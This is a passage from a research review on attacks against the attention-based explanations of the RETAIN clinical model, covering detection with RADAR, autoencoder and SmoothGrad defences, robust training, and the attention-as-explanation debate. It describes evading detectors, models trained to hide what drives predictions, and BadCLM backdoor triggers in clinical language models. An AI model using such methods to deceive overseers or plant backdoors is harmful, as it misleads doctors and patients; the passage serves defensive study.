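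The three variants changed the explanations about equally well, and Razmi and colleagues found that they differed mainly in how easily a detector could catch them. Penalising changes in the logit, or demanding a margin of confidence, therefore seems to have hindered the attack only a little. If RETAIN's explanation were hard to change without changing its prediction, these stricter variants should have done clearly worse.

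The size of the effect is much less certain. Razmi and colleagues show the attack results only in charts and give no average ratios in the text. They mark the region of each chart where the edited explanation is closer to the target than to the original, and they describe one setting, the Confident attack with $\lambda_{size}=0.5$, as having a "reasonably high success rate". But they don't define a success rate for explanations or report the share of patients whose explanations ended up closer to the target. Razmi Marani's thesis has no table of attack results either.

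The published results also lack a comparison with random edits of the same size, which Ghorbani and colleagues included for images. Without it, readers can't tell how much of the change came from the attacker's search and how much would come from any edits to the same cells, such as ordinary recording errors.

### Edits in the last hours

When Razmi and colleagues set $\lambda_{size}$ to zero, removing the penalty on edits, the average changes were still concentrated in the last hours of the record. They point out that these hours also have the largest contribution scores, both in the model and in a doctor's judgement.

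Another possible explanation is that RETAIN's attention networks run backwards in time, so a late edit can directly affect the attention on more hours than an early one.

The data preparation probably contributes as well. Sun and colleagues padded short records at the beginning, so at least half the patients have 16 or more early hours with no data. If the model ignores the padding, an attacker gains nothing by editing it, and the average edit for those hours will be small even if the attack changes early readings in longer records. Comparing only patients with a full 48 hours of data would separate this effect from the others.

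Most of the edits that Wang and colleagues used to change an LSTM's predicted class, rather than an interpretation, also fell in recent hours, as in the earlier attack by Sun and colleagues. In that earlier attack, however, respiratory rate, oxygen saturation and sodium tended to be more vulnerable earlier in the record. Inspecting only the last few hours could therefore catch many edits but miss some.

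Razmi and colleagues justify a small $K$ by the fact that the large scores are concentrated in the last hours. Scores from much earlier hours are often close to zero, so a large $K$ fills the lists with cells that hardly matter, and many of them stay on both lists whatever the attack does. With $K=912$, both lists contain every cell, and only changes of sign can reduce the overlap.

The time-weighted measure needs an even smaller $K$ because each hour has only 19 cells. If $K$ were 5, two random orderings of those cells would share 1.3 of their top five on average, before accounting for signs. The paper's explanation of this choice appears to swap the two measures, since it assigns the smaller, hourly $K$ to the measure that covers the whole record.

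### One patient, two settings

Razmi and colleagues also show one patient's record before and after the Confident attack. A few large edits moved the patient's scores away from their original values and towards the target. The example helps illustrate the attack, but Razmi and colleagues don't explain how they chose this patient, so readers can't tell whether the result is typical.

It is unclear which $\lambda_{size}$ this example uses, because the text gives 0.5 and the caption gives 5. The thesis has the same mismatch. A weight of 5 penalises each edit ten times as heavily, so the same few edits would be evidence of a much stronger attack. The right value may be 0.5, since Razmi and colleagues also use it in their defence experiments.

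Descriptions of the task also vary. Razmi and colleagues say the data are labelled for mortality, but they present an example explanation as a prediction of heart failure. The thesis uses both descriptions in the same paragraph. Mortality is almost certainly correct, because Sun and colleagues labelled the records by death in hospital and Wang and colleagues used the same counts for a mortality model. The mistake doesn't affect the calculations, but it weakens one argument for the time-weighted measure. Razmi and colleagues justify giving some hours more weight because they are closer to the onset of disease, but a record labelled only by death in hospital doesn't mark any onset.

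### Models, codes and clinicians

All the attack results come from RETAIN, and they don't show whether the attack works equally well on a copy of the model trained from a different random start. Such a copy could make similar predictions with quite different attention weights, so testing the attack on one would be useful even on the same dataset.

The experiments used only continuous measurements, not the medical codes on which Choi and colleagues tested RETAIN. An attacker can only add or remove a whole code, so the attack would need some way to turn the small steps of gradient descent into such changes. A doctor might also notice a false diagnosis more easily than a slightly altered laboratory value. It is unknown whether an attacker could still produce a chosen explanation by changing a handful of codes.

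Razmi and colleagues also did not ask clinicians to judge the edited records. They argue that the edits are hard to detect because there are few of them, but a single impossible value can reveal an edit. The attack formula does not keep values within the rescaled range of 0 to 1, so unless the code adds a limit, an edited heart rate could be higher than any in the dataset. A simple test would be to mix edited and original records and ask intensive-care doctors to pick out the edited ones. A second group could then compare the explanations, to find out whether the changes recorded by the three measures would alter what a doctor believes about the patient.

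## Detecting the edits and restoring the explanation

If software could flag edited records, doctors would not have to find them by eye. Razmi and colleagues tested an existing detector, RADAR, against their attack. They also proposed a defence that tries to recover the original explanation whether or not anyone has noticed the edit.

### How RADAR works

RADAR's developers built it to catch conventional adversarial examples. *Towards the Robustness of Deep Learning Systems Against Adversarial Examples* (Wang, 2022), a dissertation by RADAR's lead author, gives the full design. The main part is a recurrent autoencoder, a network that compresses a record and then rebuilds it. The encoder processes the 48 hours in both directions and compresses them into two lists, of 16 and 32 numbers. The decoder rebuilds all 912 values from these lists, with an attention step that adds some information about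 individual hours.

Wang trained the autoencoder on clean records only, so it learned which values usually occur together and how they usually change over time. If a record breaks those patterns, the rebuilt version tends to differ from it. Write $A(X)$ for the rebuilt version of record $X$. RADAR makes three checks:

- Reconstruction error is the size of the difference between $X$ and $A(X)$, measured by a norm such as L1 or L∞.
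- Prediction divergence is the difference between the model's predictions for $X$ and for $A(X)$. RADAR measures it with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence.
- Prediction uncertainty is the entropy of the prediction for $A(X)$. If the predicted risk is $q$, the entropy is $-q\ln q-(1-q)\ln(1-q)$, which is highest at a risk of 50%.

RADAR flags a record if any of the three exceeds its threshold. Wang set the thresholds so that 95% of clean records passed.

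The last two checks work because rebuilding a record tends to undo part of an edit. Suppose a patient has a 10% risk of death, and an attacker edits the record until the model predicts 55%. The model might predict 30% from the rebuilt record, which is far from 55% and fairly uncertain. The next table compares this case with an unedited record and an interpretation attack on the same patient. The risks are invented, and the other two columns follow from them.

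| Record | Risk as received | Risk after rebuilding | Divergence | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 10% | 11% | 0.0001 | 0.35 |
| Conventional adversarial example | 55% | 30% | 0.032 | 0.61 |
| Interpretation attack | 10% | 12% | 0.0005 | 0.37 |

A threshold that catches the conventional example could easily miss the interpretation attack, whose values are close to those of the unedited record. In Wang's tests on an LSTM, the uncertainty check caught more adversarial examples than the other two checks.

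### What RADAR caught

On RETAIN, RADAR detected 100% of the conventional adversarial examples but far fewer of the interpretation attacks. Razmi and colleagues show the detection rate for interpretation attacks only in a chart, but Razmi Marani reports in the thesis that two thirds of the edited records evaded RADAR when the attack used a well-chosen loss function.

If RADAR caught about a third of the edited records, the claim in the paper's introduction that the attack is "not detectable" is too strong. A third is well above the 5% of clean records that RADAR flags at Wang's thresholds, assuming the RETAIN tests used the same thresholds. That would still be a poor detection rate for a hospital. If one record in 1,000 had been edited, RADAR would flag about 50 clean records for every 1,000 it checked and find the edited one only a third of the time, so roughly one alarm in 150 would be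 real.

The edits were harder to find in the record when the attack penalized their size more heavily. With a light penalty, the basic attack often pushed records close to the decision boundary, where the output checks could catch them, while the KL and Confident attacks kept the outputs closer to normal. But with a heavy penalty, the basic attack rarely came near the boundary and was harder to detect than the KL attack. The Confident attack was generally the hardest to detect from the outputs.

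Part of the gap between 100% and a third may come from how the attacks were compared. Razmi and colleagues don't describe the conventional attack they used or the size of its edits, and Wang found that larger edits were easier to detect. A conventional attack can also require a margin of confidence, as the Confident attack does. A fair comparison would give both kinds of attack the same margin and the same total amount of editing.

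RADAR's response to an alarm would also need to change. In Wang's experiments, the software switched the predicted class of every flagged record, because a successful conventional attack on a two-class model has usually made the prediction wrong. An interpretation attack does not change the prediction, so if the model had correctly predicted survival and RADAR detected the edit, switching the class would make the prediction wrong.

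### What a detector would have to check

RADAR's divergence and uncertainty checks measure only predictions, and the attack formula includes class-preserving terms meant to keep those predictions normal. No check on the prediction alone can distinguish two records that receive the same prediction. Rebuilding the record first helps only if the model's prediction for the rebuilt record reveals the edit.

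That leaves the reconstruction error for detecting a few edits among 912 values. Suppose the autoencoder normally misses each value by about 0.01, so a clean record has a total error of about 9.1. An edit of 0.3 would raise this to at most 9.4, which could be within the normal range. The largest single error would show the edit much more clearly if it rose from, say, 0.05 to 0.3. But a sudden change in a real patient's condition could produce the same jump.

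A more direct check would compare the explanations of the received and rebuilt records:

$$
D(X)=\lVert \omega(X)-\omega(A(X))\rVert
$$

If removing a few unusual values changes the contribution scores much more than it does for clean records, the explanation is worth re-examining. This check follows from how the attack works, but the published experiments don't include it. It would also raise false alarms, and an attacker who knew about it could add $D$ to the attack formula as a fourth term to minimise.

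Another option is to train several copies of RETAIN from different random starts and compare their explanations. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, a checklist for judging explanations in clinical software, recommends repeated training to estimate how certain an explanation is. The same comparison might expose an attack, because edits designed for one copy's attention weights may not have the same effect on another's. However, an attacker who had all the copies could target them together.

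A detector could also use information that the attacker hasn't changed. Wang developed a second detector, MATCH, that compares a patient's discharge notes with the numerical record and flags pairs that are inconsistent. In tests, the attacks changed up to 16% of the words in the notes and didn't change the numbers. When 16% of the words were changed, MATCH could catch more than 60% of the edited notes while wrongly flagging 20% to 30% of the clean ones, depending on the attack.

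For an attack on RETAIN, the notes would be the untouched source. MATCH might not work as well against this attack, because it compares features from models trained to predict readmission, and those features may omit details that hardly affect the prediction. If the attacker has edited only the prepared table, a hospital can more simply prepare the table again from the original database and look for differences.

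### Explaining a rebuilt record

As a defence, Razmi and colleagues propose repairing edited records with the same type of autoencoder that RADAR uses to flag them. The software passes every incoming record $X$ through the autoencoder $A$, runs RETAIN on the rebuilt record $A(X)$, and shows the doctor the contribution scores $\omega(A(X))$ instead of $\omega(X)$.

An attacker raised the invented patient's creatinine from 0.40 to 0.70. If the autoencoder rebuilds that value as 0.45 and leaves the other values alone, a sixth of the edit remains. If the variable-level attention responds in proportion to the edit, the change in attention should also shrink to a sixth of its original size.

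| | Original record | Edited record | Rebuilt record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine value, visit 2 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Contribution of heart rate, visit 2 | 1.08 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| Contribution of creatinine, visit 2 | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| Risk | 69% | 69% | 68% |

Heart rate is again the main reason, even though the repair wasn't perfect.

Razmi and colleagues give two reasons to expect this. First, the attack makes a few large edits to influential cells, and an autoencoder trained on normal records tends to smooth away sudden, isolated changes. Second, the contribution scores vary fairly smoothly, so once the edits are gone, the surrounding hours contain enough information to recover the original explanation.

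The training method is a possible weakness. Researchers often train a denoising autoencoder to rebuild clean records from deliberately corrupted ones, but this one learned only to copy clean records. If it copies very well, it might copy an edit too, especially since its attention step can let information about individual hours bypass the compressed lists.

### The comparison with SmoothGrad

Razmi and colleagues compared their defence with SmoothGrad, a method from 2017 that adds random noise to the input many times and averages the explanations:

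$$
\bar\omega(X)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\omega(X+\varepsilon_i)
$$

Each $\varepsilon_i$ is a separately drawn table of random noise. SmoothGrad gave its best results with a noise level of 0.1 and 50 noisy copies, so these settings were used. Both defences were tested against the Confident attack with $\kappa=0.8$ and $\lambda_{size}=0.5$ on 100 records. The autoencoder did better than SmoothGrad on all three measures of how far the explanation had moved towards the target. It also needs only one run of RETAIN per record instead of 50.

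SmoothGrad suits explanations that change abruptly after a tiny edit. In the small ReLU network from the discussion of gradient explanations, changing each input by 0.01 reversed the explanation from (1, 0) to (0, 1). With a noise level of 0.1, SmoothGrad gives about (0.53, 0.47) before the edit and (0.47, 0.53) after it. The noise is much larger than the edit, so SmoothGrad averages the gradients over almost the same inputs in both cases.

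The edit to the invented patient's creatinine is 0.3, three times the noise level. Her creatinine would still average the false value of 0.70 across the noisy copies. If RETAIN's scores changed linearly with the inputs, the noise would average out and SmoothGrad would return the attacked explanation almost unchanged. Its weak result here doesn't mean it is a poor explanation method in general. *Signal or noise?* tested how faithful 12 methods were, rather than how well they resisted attack, on 90 networks that classify heart tracings. It found that changing the parts SmoothGrad marked as important made the networks' accuracy fall especially fast.

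Razmi Marani reports a 0.4 improvement in the top-K measure over SmoothGrad, not over having no defence. The measure is presumably the ratio of overlap with the target to overlap with the original. A fall from 1.2 to 0.8 would make the explanation closer to the original than to the target, but a fall from 2.0 to 1.6 would leave it closer to the target. Neither the paper nor the thesis gives the two values in its text. Both show the results as charts of medians and quartiles, so readers can't tell how many patients got their original explanation back.

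In the thesis, Razmi Marani passed both the original and the edited record through the autoencoder before comparing their explanations. The test therefore measured whether the two rebuilt records had similar explanations, not whether the defence restored the explanation the doctor would have seen before the attack. An autoencoder that returned the same average record for every patient would make the two explanations identical, even though neither would describe the patient.

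To rule this out, the researchers would have to compare $\omega(A(X))$ with $\omega(X)$ on clean records and check that RETAIN still predicts well from rebuilt ones, but they report neither test. A filter that replaces each value with the median of its neighbouring hours would also be a useful baseline, because it removes isolated spikes without training.

### Real deterioration and informed attackers

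A patient's creatinine can jump from 0.40 to 0.70 because of actual kidney failure. Her record would then contain the same numbers as the edited one, so the autoencoder would rebuild it in the same way. If the defence restores heart rate as the main reason after an attack, it must also give heart rate as the main reason for this patient, hiding her kidney problem from her doctor.

No autoencoder can avoid this conflict when the two tables are identical. It can only produce a result closer to whichever version looks more like its training records. Only about 9.5% of the records in this dataset come from patients who died, so an autoencoder trained on a representative sample would learn mostly from survivors and might smooth away some of the most important changes. A safer design would show both explanations when they differ and highlight the values the autoencoder changed, so that the doctor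 could check the creatinine reading with the laboratory.

The experiments also assume an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. Razmi and colleagues designed the edits against RETAIN alone and added the autoencoder afterwards. An attacker who knew about it would replace the first term of the attack formula with

$$
\lambda_{exp}\,\lVert \omega(A(\tilde X))-\omega^\dagger\rVert
$$

The autoencoder is a neural network, so an attacker can run gradient descent through it and RETAIN together. The search would then favour edits that remain after the autoencoder rebuilds the record, such as a gradual rise in creatinine over several hours instead of a single spike. This attack might need more editing and might fail, but it could also produce records that look more natural to a doctor. The attacker already has RETAIN's parameters in this scenario, so it is optimistic to assume that the autoencoder,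 which would run in the same software, stays secret. Wang warns that attackers can often break defences supported only by experiments by developing a stronger attack.

A hospital would also have to decide which record to use for the prediction. Razmi and colleagues take the explanation from the rebuilt record but don't specify the source of the displayed prediction. If the prediction still comes from the original record, the sum rule no longer connects it to the explanation, because the scores add up to the rebuilt record's logit minus the bias. That logit may even belong to the other class, so a doctor could see a prediction of death next to the reasons for a prediction of survival.

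Taking both from the rebuilt record would fix the mismatch, but the autoencoder could then change predictions as well as explanations.

### Training for stable explanations

Another approach is to train the model so that its explanation changes less when someone edits the record. Several methods do this, and they penalise different things. The invented edit to creatinine is a useful test of these methods because its direct effect on the logit, +0.75 per unit of creatinine, is cancelled by its effect through the attention, which averages -0.75 per unit.

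| Training method | What it penalises | Size for the invented edit |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Worse predictions after an edit | 0 |
| Input-gradient regularisation | Change in the logit per unit of editing | 0 |
| SENN's stability penalty | Gap between that change and the displayed coefficient | 0.75 |
| Attribution regularisation | Total change in the contribution scores | 1.08 |

Adversarial training adds edited examples to the training data, with their correct labels, so that the model learns to predict correctly despite the edits. Input-gradient regularisation trains the model to be less sensitive to small changes in its input. Here it penalises the gradient of the logit, though some versions use the gradient of the prediction error. Both methods could reduce the effect of conventional attacks on RETAIN, but neither penalises an edit that leaves the logit unchanged, however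 much it rearranges the scores. They might still help indirectly, if making the model's predictions steadier also made its attention steadier. Razmi and colleagues list adversarial training as future work.

SENN, the self-explaining network by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, adds its stability penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, to the usual prediction error. A larger $\lambda$ favours steady coefficients over accuracy. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell only from 99.11% with no penalty to 98.7% with the largest one they used. They found the same trade-off on breast cancer and criminal reoffending data, though a moderate penalty often improved accuracy slightly. In one example, the penalty made the explanations more consistent for two people whose records in the reoffending data differed only in the entry for race.

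These results don't establish how much the penalty would impair RETAIN, which can learn interactions between measurements only through attention. A strong stability penalty would suppress those interactions along with the responses an attacker exploits.

Attribution regularisation goes straight to the explanation. Tang and colleagues describe a simple version that penalises the distance between the explanations of a training example and of slightly altered copies. Written for RETAIN, the training would minimise

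$$
L(X)+\lambda\,\lVert\omega(X')-\omega(X)\rVert
$$

where $L$ is the prediction error and $X'$ is an altered copy of the record $X$. Ideally, $X'$ would be the worst copy that an attacker could find, since random changes may miss it.

For gradient explanations, this penalty requires second derivatives, which slowed training in tests by Tang and colleagues. Training with the penalty took 6.1 seconds per batch of images, compared with 1.2 seconds for their own method, ATEX. RETAIN would avoid most of this extra time because training on its scores needs only first derivatives, which also makes it convenient to attack. The experiments on RETAIN don't test this defense.

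ATEX avoids second derivatives by controlling predictions instead of explanations. It moves each training image in directions that, according to the gradient explanation, should not affect the prediction, and trains the model to keep the prediction the same. In a test on small pictures of clothing, using an untargeted attack with a pixel limit of 0.08, the average overlap between the most important pixels before and after the attack was 0.702 with ATEX, 0.685 with the direct penalty and 0.484 with a smoothed network alone. ATEX's accuracy was 87.0% at this setting, slightly below the 88.4% it reached when trained against edits a quarter of the size.

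The method suits gradients because a model whose output doesn't change in a given direction has no gradient in that direction. It would help less with RETAIN, whose scores can be swapped without changing the output.

### Recent work on health records

*DARE* (2023) tested some of these training methods on medical text. It compared ordinary, adversarially trained and attribution-regularised models on three collections of text, one of them from MIMIC-III. The results may not apply to small changes in laboratory values, because edits to text replace whole words.

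*An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records* (Edin et al., 2024) studied medical coding, in which a model assigns standard diagnosis and procedure codes to a patient's notes. Training the model to be robust improved its explanations. When this training was combined with a new explanation method, the explanations were about as good as, or better than, those of a model trained on evidence that people had marked in the notes.

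The improvement concerns notes that nobody has tampered with. A model may highlight the right words in a clean note and still highlight the wrong ones after an attacker edits it. To show resistance to such edits, the researchers would have to search for edits that leave the predicted code unchanged but change the highlighted words, then compare models trained with and without the robustness method.

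*The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025) also found that input-gradient regularisation did about as well overall as training on marked evidence, though it produced fewer exact matches. The paper adds that regularisation still used marked evidence to choose the threshold above which a word counts as part of the explanation.

Other studies test whether explanations stay stable under changes not designed to mislead. *Explainability in action* added small random noise to tables of patient data and found that an explanation from LIME could shift noticeably while the predicted class stayed the same. The explanations built into two other models, TabNet and the explainable boosting machine, changed little. TabNet uses attention, so this is mildly encouraging for built-in explanations. But the noise was random and, according to the study, doesn't represent realistic changes in patients.

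*Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* measured how much the explanation's ranking of the pixels shifted after changes that shouldn't affect a diagnosis, such as slightly brightening or blurring the photograph. A similar audit of hospital records could round laboratory values or move the times of readings by a few minutes. Such audits may not yet be routine. *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* identifies eight kinds of robustness, including robustness to missing data and to adversarial attacks, but does not list the stability of explanations as a separate category.

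For an attack, the worst case matters more than the average. Applied to RETAIN's contribution scores, the worst-case measure that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used would be

$$
\hat L(X)=\max_{\lVert X'-X\rVert\le\epsilon}\frac{\lVert\omega(X')-\omega(X)\rVert_2}{\lVert X'-X\rVert_2}
$$

The invented edit has a ratio of about 2.5, compared with 0.75 if the attention had stayed fixed. The measure does not constrain the prediction, so the search could pick an edit that also changes the predicted risk. Requiring the risk to stay within, say, one percentage point of its original value would make the measure a direct test for interpretation attacks.

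## Misleading attention without editing the record

The attack on RETAIN edits a patient's record, not the trained model, but attention can also mislead when the record is correct. Some researchers have overwritten the attention weights inside a trained model to see whether the prediction depends on them. This is a laboratory test rather than an outsider's attack, because anyone able to change the weights during the calculation could more easily falsify what the doctor sees. Other researchers have trained models so that their attention hides what drives the prediction. Anyone who builds or supplies a model could do this, and it would affect every patient the model is used on.

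### Swapping the weights in a fixed model

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested a common design for classifying text. A recurrent network processes the text in both directions and produces a hidden state for each word, and the model averages these states using softmax attention weights.

They reasoned that if the weights explain the prediction, very different weights should change it. They therefore kept the hidden states and the output layer fixed and searched, separately for each text, for replacement weights $\tilde\alpha$ that solve

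$$
\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde\alpha,\alpha)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |p(\tilde\alpha)-p(\alpha)|\le 0.01
$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability. JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which RADAR uses to compare predictions and which here measures the distance between two sets of weights. It is 0 for identical sets and about 0.69 for sets that share no words. If 60% of the attention moves from some words, leaving them with none, to words that previously had none, the distance is 60% of 0.69, or 0.42.

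A three-word text shows why the search can succeed. Suppose the words would produce logits of 1, 2 and 3 if each had all the attention. Putting all the attention on the middle word gives a logit of 2, and so does splitting it equally between the other two. The distance between these two attention distributions is the maximum possible, but the prediction is the same.

The search fails when the prediction depends mainly on one word. If three words have logits of 0, 0 and 5 and the last word has 90% of the attention, the overall logit is 4.5. The search can't lower that word's weight below about 77% without changing the probability by more than 0.01.

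Two of the tasks used MIMIC-III hospital discharge summaries, which averaged about 2,000 words. In one, the model had to recognise whether a summary carried the diagnosis code for diabetes, and in the other it had to tell chronic from acute anaemia.

The search found very different weights when the model predicted no diabetes, but only fairly similar ones when it predicted diabetes. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words, like the last word in the example above, reliably indicate diabetes, so the prediction changes greatly without them. They call this an exception. In every dataset, including anaemia, they found many texts in which one word had a large weight and quite different weights gave almost the same output.

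They also compared the ranking of words by attention with rankings by gradient and by how much deleting each word changed the prediction. The table gives the average Kendall correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The last column comes from a simpler model that processes each word separately before applying attention.

| Class | Attention and gradient | Attention and deletion | Attention and gradient, simpler model |
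|---|---|---|---|
| No diabetes | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Diabetes | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Acute anaemia | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Chronic anaemia | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.81 |

The simpler model's attention agrees much better with its gradients than the recurrent model's does. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent network weakens this agreement because it mixes information from all the words before the attention layer weights them.

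The two tests don't always agree. Positive diabetes predictions were the hardest to preserve with swapped weights, which suggests that attention matters for them, yet they have the lowest correlations in the table. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients are not a true standard either, that hundreds of irrelevant words may add noise to the rankings, and that the model's own attention layer might be very unlikely to produce the swapped weights.

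### Weights that a trained model would produce

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, based their reply on that last concession. A model learns its attention layer together with its other parts. The search disconnects the layer from those parts and picks new weights for each text independently, with thousands of weights to adjust and only one probability to preserve. They consider it unsurprising that such a search succeeds. They add that finding another explanation for a prediction doesn't make the original one false.

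They proposed a stricter test, which trains a second model, the adversary, to imitate the first model's predictions while using different attention. For each text, its training minimises

$$
|p_a-p_b|-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\Vert\,\alpha_b)
$$

where $a$ marks the adversary and $b$ the original model. A larger $\lambda$ rewards greater differences in attention. The adversary must compute its weights from the text, using one set of parameters for every patient, so it has far less freedom than the search by Jain and Wallace.

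The next table gives the results on the two clinical tasks for the most accurate adversaries with an average attention distance of at least 0.4, and for a model that has to give every word the same weight.

| | Diabetes | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|
| F1 of the original model | 0.775 | 0.938 |
| F1 with equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 |
| F1 of the adversary | 0.775 | 0.942 |
| Average change in predicted probability | 0.015 | 0.017 |
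| Average attention distance (maximum 0.69) | 0.409 | 0.481 |

On both tasks, a working model made almost the same predictions with much of its attention on different words. For diabetes, the distance is equivalent to moving 59% of the attention to entirely different words, and for anaemia it is equivalent to moving 69%. Chance variation in training doesn't explain shifts this large, because models trained only to copy the predictions, with $\lambda=0$, ended up at distances of just 0.098 for diabetes and 0.056 for anaemia.

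Larger distances eventually reduced accuracy. At a distance of 0.646, the diabetes adversary's F1 fell to 0.690, below that of the model with equal weights. The anaemia adversary's F1 was still 0.938 at 0.576 but fell to 0.895 at 0.666. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that misleading weights exist for these tasks, but that the search with swapped weights made them seem much easier to find than they are.

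They also trained eight ordinary models from different random starts. For patients without diabetes, attention already varied fairly arbitrarily between these models, so it is less impressive that a search can change it. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) likewise found that attention-based explanations consistently differed between models that varied only in their random start.

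Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the original attention weights contain anything useful by giving them to a simpler model that processes each word in isolation. If the weights mark important words, they should help this model too.

| Weights given to the simpler model | Diabetes F1 | Anaemia F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Learned by the simpler model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 |
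| Taken from the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Taken from an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 |

For comparison, answering "yes" for every patient would score about 0.33 for diabetes and 0.78 for chronic anaemia. The original weights were clearly informative, particularly for diabetes. The adversary's diabetes weights were much less useful, and Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that those weights are not an equally good explanation.

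That conclusion is weaker than it looks because the weights in the last row come from adversaries with $\lambda=0.001$, and at this setting the diabetes adversary's own F1 had fallen to 0.690. The adversary that matched the original model's accuracy used a smaller $\lambda$, and its weights were not tested in the simpler model.

The anaemia result also supports the opposite conclusion, since the adversary's weights were as useful as the original ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter call it an outlier and attribute it partly to the adversary's weights staying closer to the original than on other tasks. But the distance was still 0.58 out of a maximum of 0.69, compared with just over 0.61 elsewhere, so two quite different sets of weights seem to be about equally useful on this task.

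Later work questioned the adversary test. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) objects that an adversary that has to copy the original model's mistakes will tend to learn similar patterns and similar attention. The test may therefore understate how much the attention could differ. It also can't show whether attention weights far from the original are a false explanation or a second valid one, unless the plausible explanations for the data are already known. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the method failed to produce different attention on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

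### Models trained to hide their reasons

An adversary of this kind is a complete model that a supplier could sell. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, pursued this possibility directly. They chose a set of forbidden words for each task and trained models to give those words little attention while still using them. If $\alpha_{forb}$ is the total attention on the forbidden words, the training adds the penalty

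$$
-\lambda\log(1-\alpha_{forb})
$$

to the usual prediction error. The penalty is almost zero when the forbidden words get 1% of the attention and very large when they get nearly all of it.

In one task, a model read short biographies and predicted whether the person was a surgeon or another kind of physician. Pruthi and colleagues had selected the data so that gender helped with the prediction. The forbidden words were those that reveal gender, such as "she" and "Mr". In another task, the model identified a person's gender, which only the pronouns in the data revealed. The table gives the results for recurrent models.

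| | Occupation | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the forbidden words | 93.3% | 63.3% |
| Accuracy, ordinary model | 96.4% | 100% |
| Attention on forbidden words, ordinary model | 50.3% | 96.8% |
| Accuracy, misleading model | 96.4% | 100% |
| Attention on forbidden words, misleading model | 0.08% | below 0.000001% |

The misleading models kept their full accuracy, which they could not have done without using the forbidden words. On a third task, judging film reviews with an irrelevant sentence attached, hiding the review from the attention display reduced a recurrent model's accuracy from 76.9% to about 61%. With the review hidden in the same way, BERT, a larger transformer, still used it and lost almost no accuracy.

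Pruthi and colleagues then showed the occupation predictions to three graduate students, with the words highlighted according to attention. The students saw 50 biographies for each type of model. They judged that gender had influenced 66% of the ordinary model's predictions and none of the misleading model's. They also rated, from 1 to 4, how well the highlighted words captured the reasons for the predictions. The misleading model scored 2.67, not far below the ordinary model's 3.00.

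The three students also failed to notice that a model trained with Wiegreffe and Pinter's method used gender, but its rating was only 1.00. It usually put nearly all its attention on one uninformative word, which looked odd. The misleading model kept its attention on relevant words such as "medicine" and off only the forbidden ones. Three students are too few to show how often people would be fooled, and none of the materials were clinical.

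The models used the forbidden words in different ways while giving them little attention. In a recurrent model, information from a forbidden word can pass into the hidden states of neighbouring words. When Pruthi and colleagues set the attention on pronouns to exactly zero after training, the recurrent model still identified gender correctly more than 99% of the time. The accuracy of a model without a recurrent network fell to about 50%, because it had been using the pronouns through tiny attention weights, which it offset by making their embeddings much larger.

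A buyer may struggle to detect such a model from its outputs. *Deceptive AI Explanations* (2020) argues that decisions and explanations alone can't expose every deception. For example, a system that consistently labels cats as dogs, with explanations that fit dogs, would seem coherent to anyone who knows neither animal.

Lyu, Bi and colleagues (2024) also manipulated attention during training in *BadCLM*, but they did it to change the prediction. They planted a backdoor in four language models that predict death in hospital from MIMIC-III notes. They inserted a short trigger such as "mn" or "cf" into some training notes, changed those notes' labels, and trained some attention heads (the separate sets of attention weights in a transformer) to focus on the trigger.

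When the trigger was present, the models gave the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time. On clean notes, their AUC stayed within 0.03 of the unaltered models'. Displaying those attention heads might reveal the attack by highlighting a meaningless pair of letters, but Lyu and colleagues don't report checking this.

### Movable and uninformative explanations

The swapped weights, the adversaries and the edited records all support the claim that an explanation can be manipulated. To support the separate claim that the explanation was never informative, a researcher has to show that it fails to identify what the model uses even when neither the record nor the model has been altered.

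The anaemia task shows that an explanation can be informative and still be changed with little effect on the predictions. The original attention weights helped a simpler model, so they contained information about the notes, but another model could make nearly the same predictions with very different weights.

Most recent research examines whether explanations are informative, and much of it criticizes raw attention weights. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) cites several studies concluding that standard attention can't truly explain a model's decisions. In a preliminary check of selected sentences, *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) found only weak and inconsistent correlations between raw attention and a measure of how much pairs of words jointly affect the output. The gradient of the output with respect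 to the attention weights correlated better with this measure.

This makes sense because a large weight has little effect if the output layer hardly uses the information it multiplies. Combining the weight with its gradient accounts for how much the output depends on that information. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* tested a method that does this on hospital records from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the database. The benchmark covered predictions of death, length of stay and a dangerous complication of diabetes. It measured how far the predicted probability fell after removing the inputs each method ranked as important, and how little it fell after removing those it ranked as unimportant.

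Gradient-weighted attention beat integrated gradients in four of six combinations of model and task, and beat every other method in at least five. It was also about 15 times faster than integrated gradients. The benchmark included neither raw attention weights nor RETAIN, so it supports gradient-weighted attention but does not settle the older dispute.

Du and colleagues explain their health-record transformer with integrated gradients rather than attention. They criticise an earlier model's attention scores for not connecting medical events to patient outcomes. Using integrated gradients avoids the dispute over attention, but leaves the explanation vulnerable to the attacks on gradient methods described earlier.

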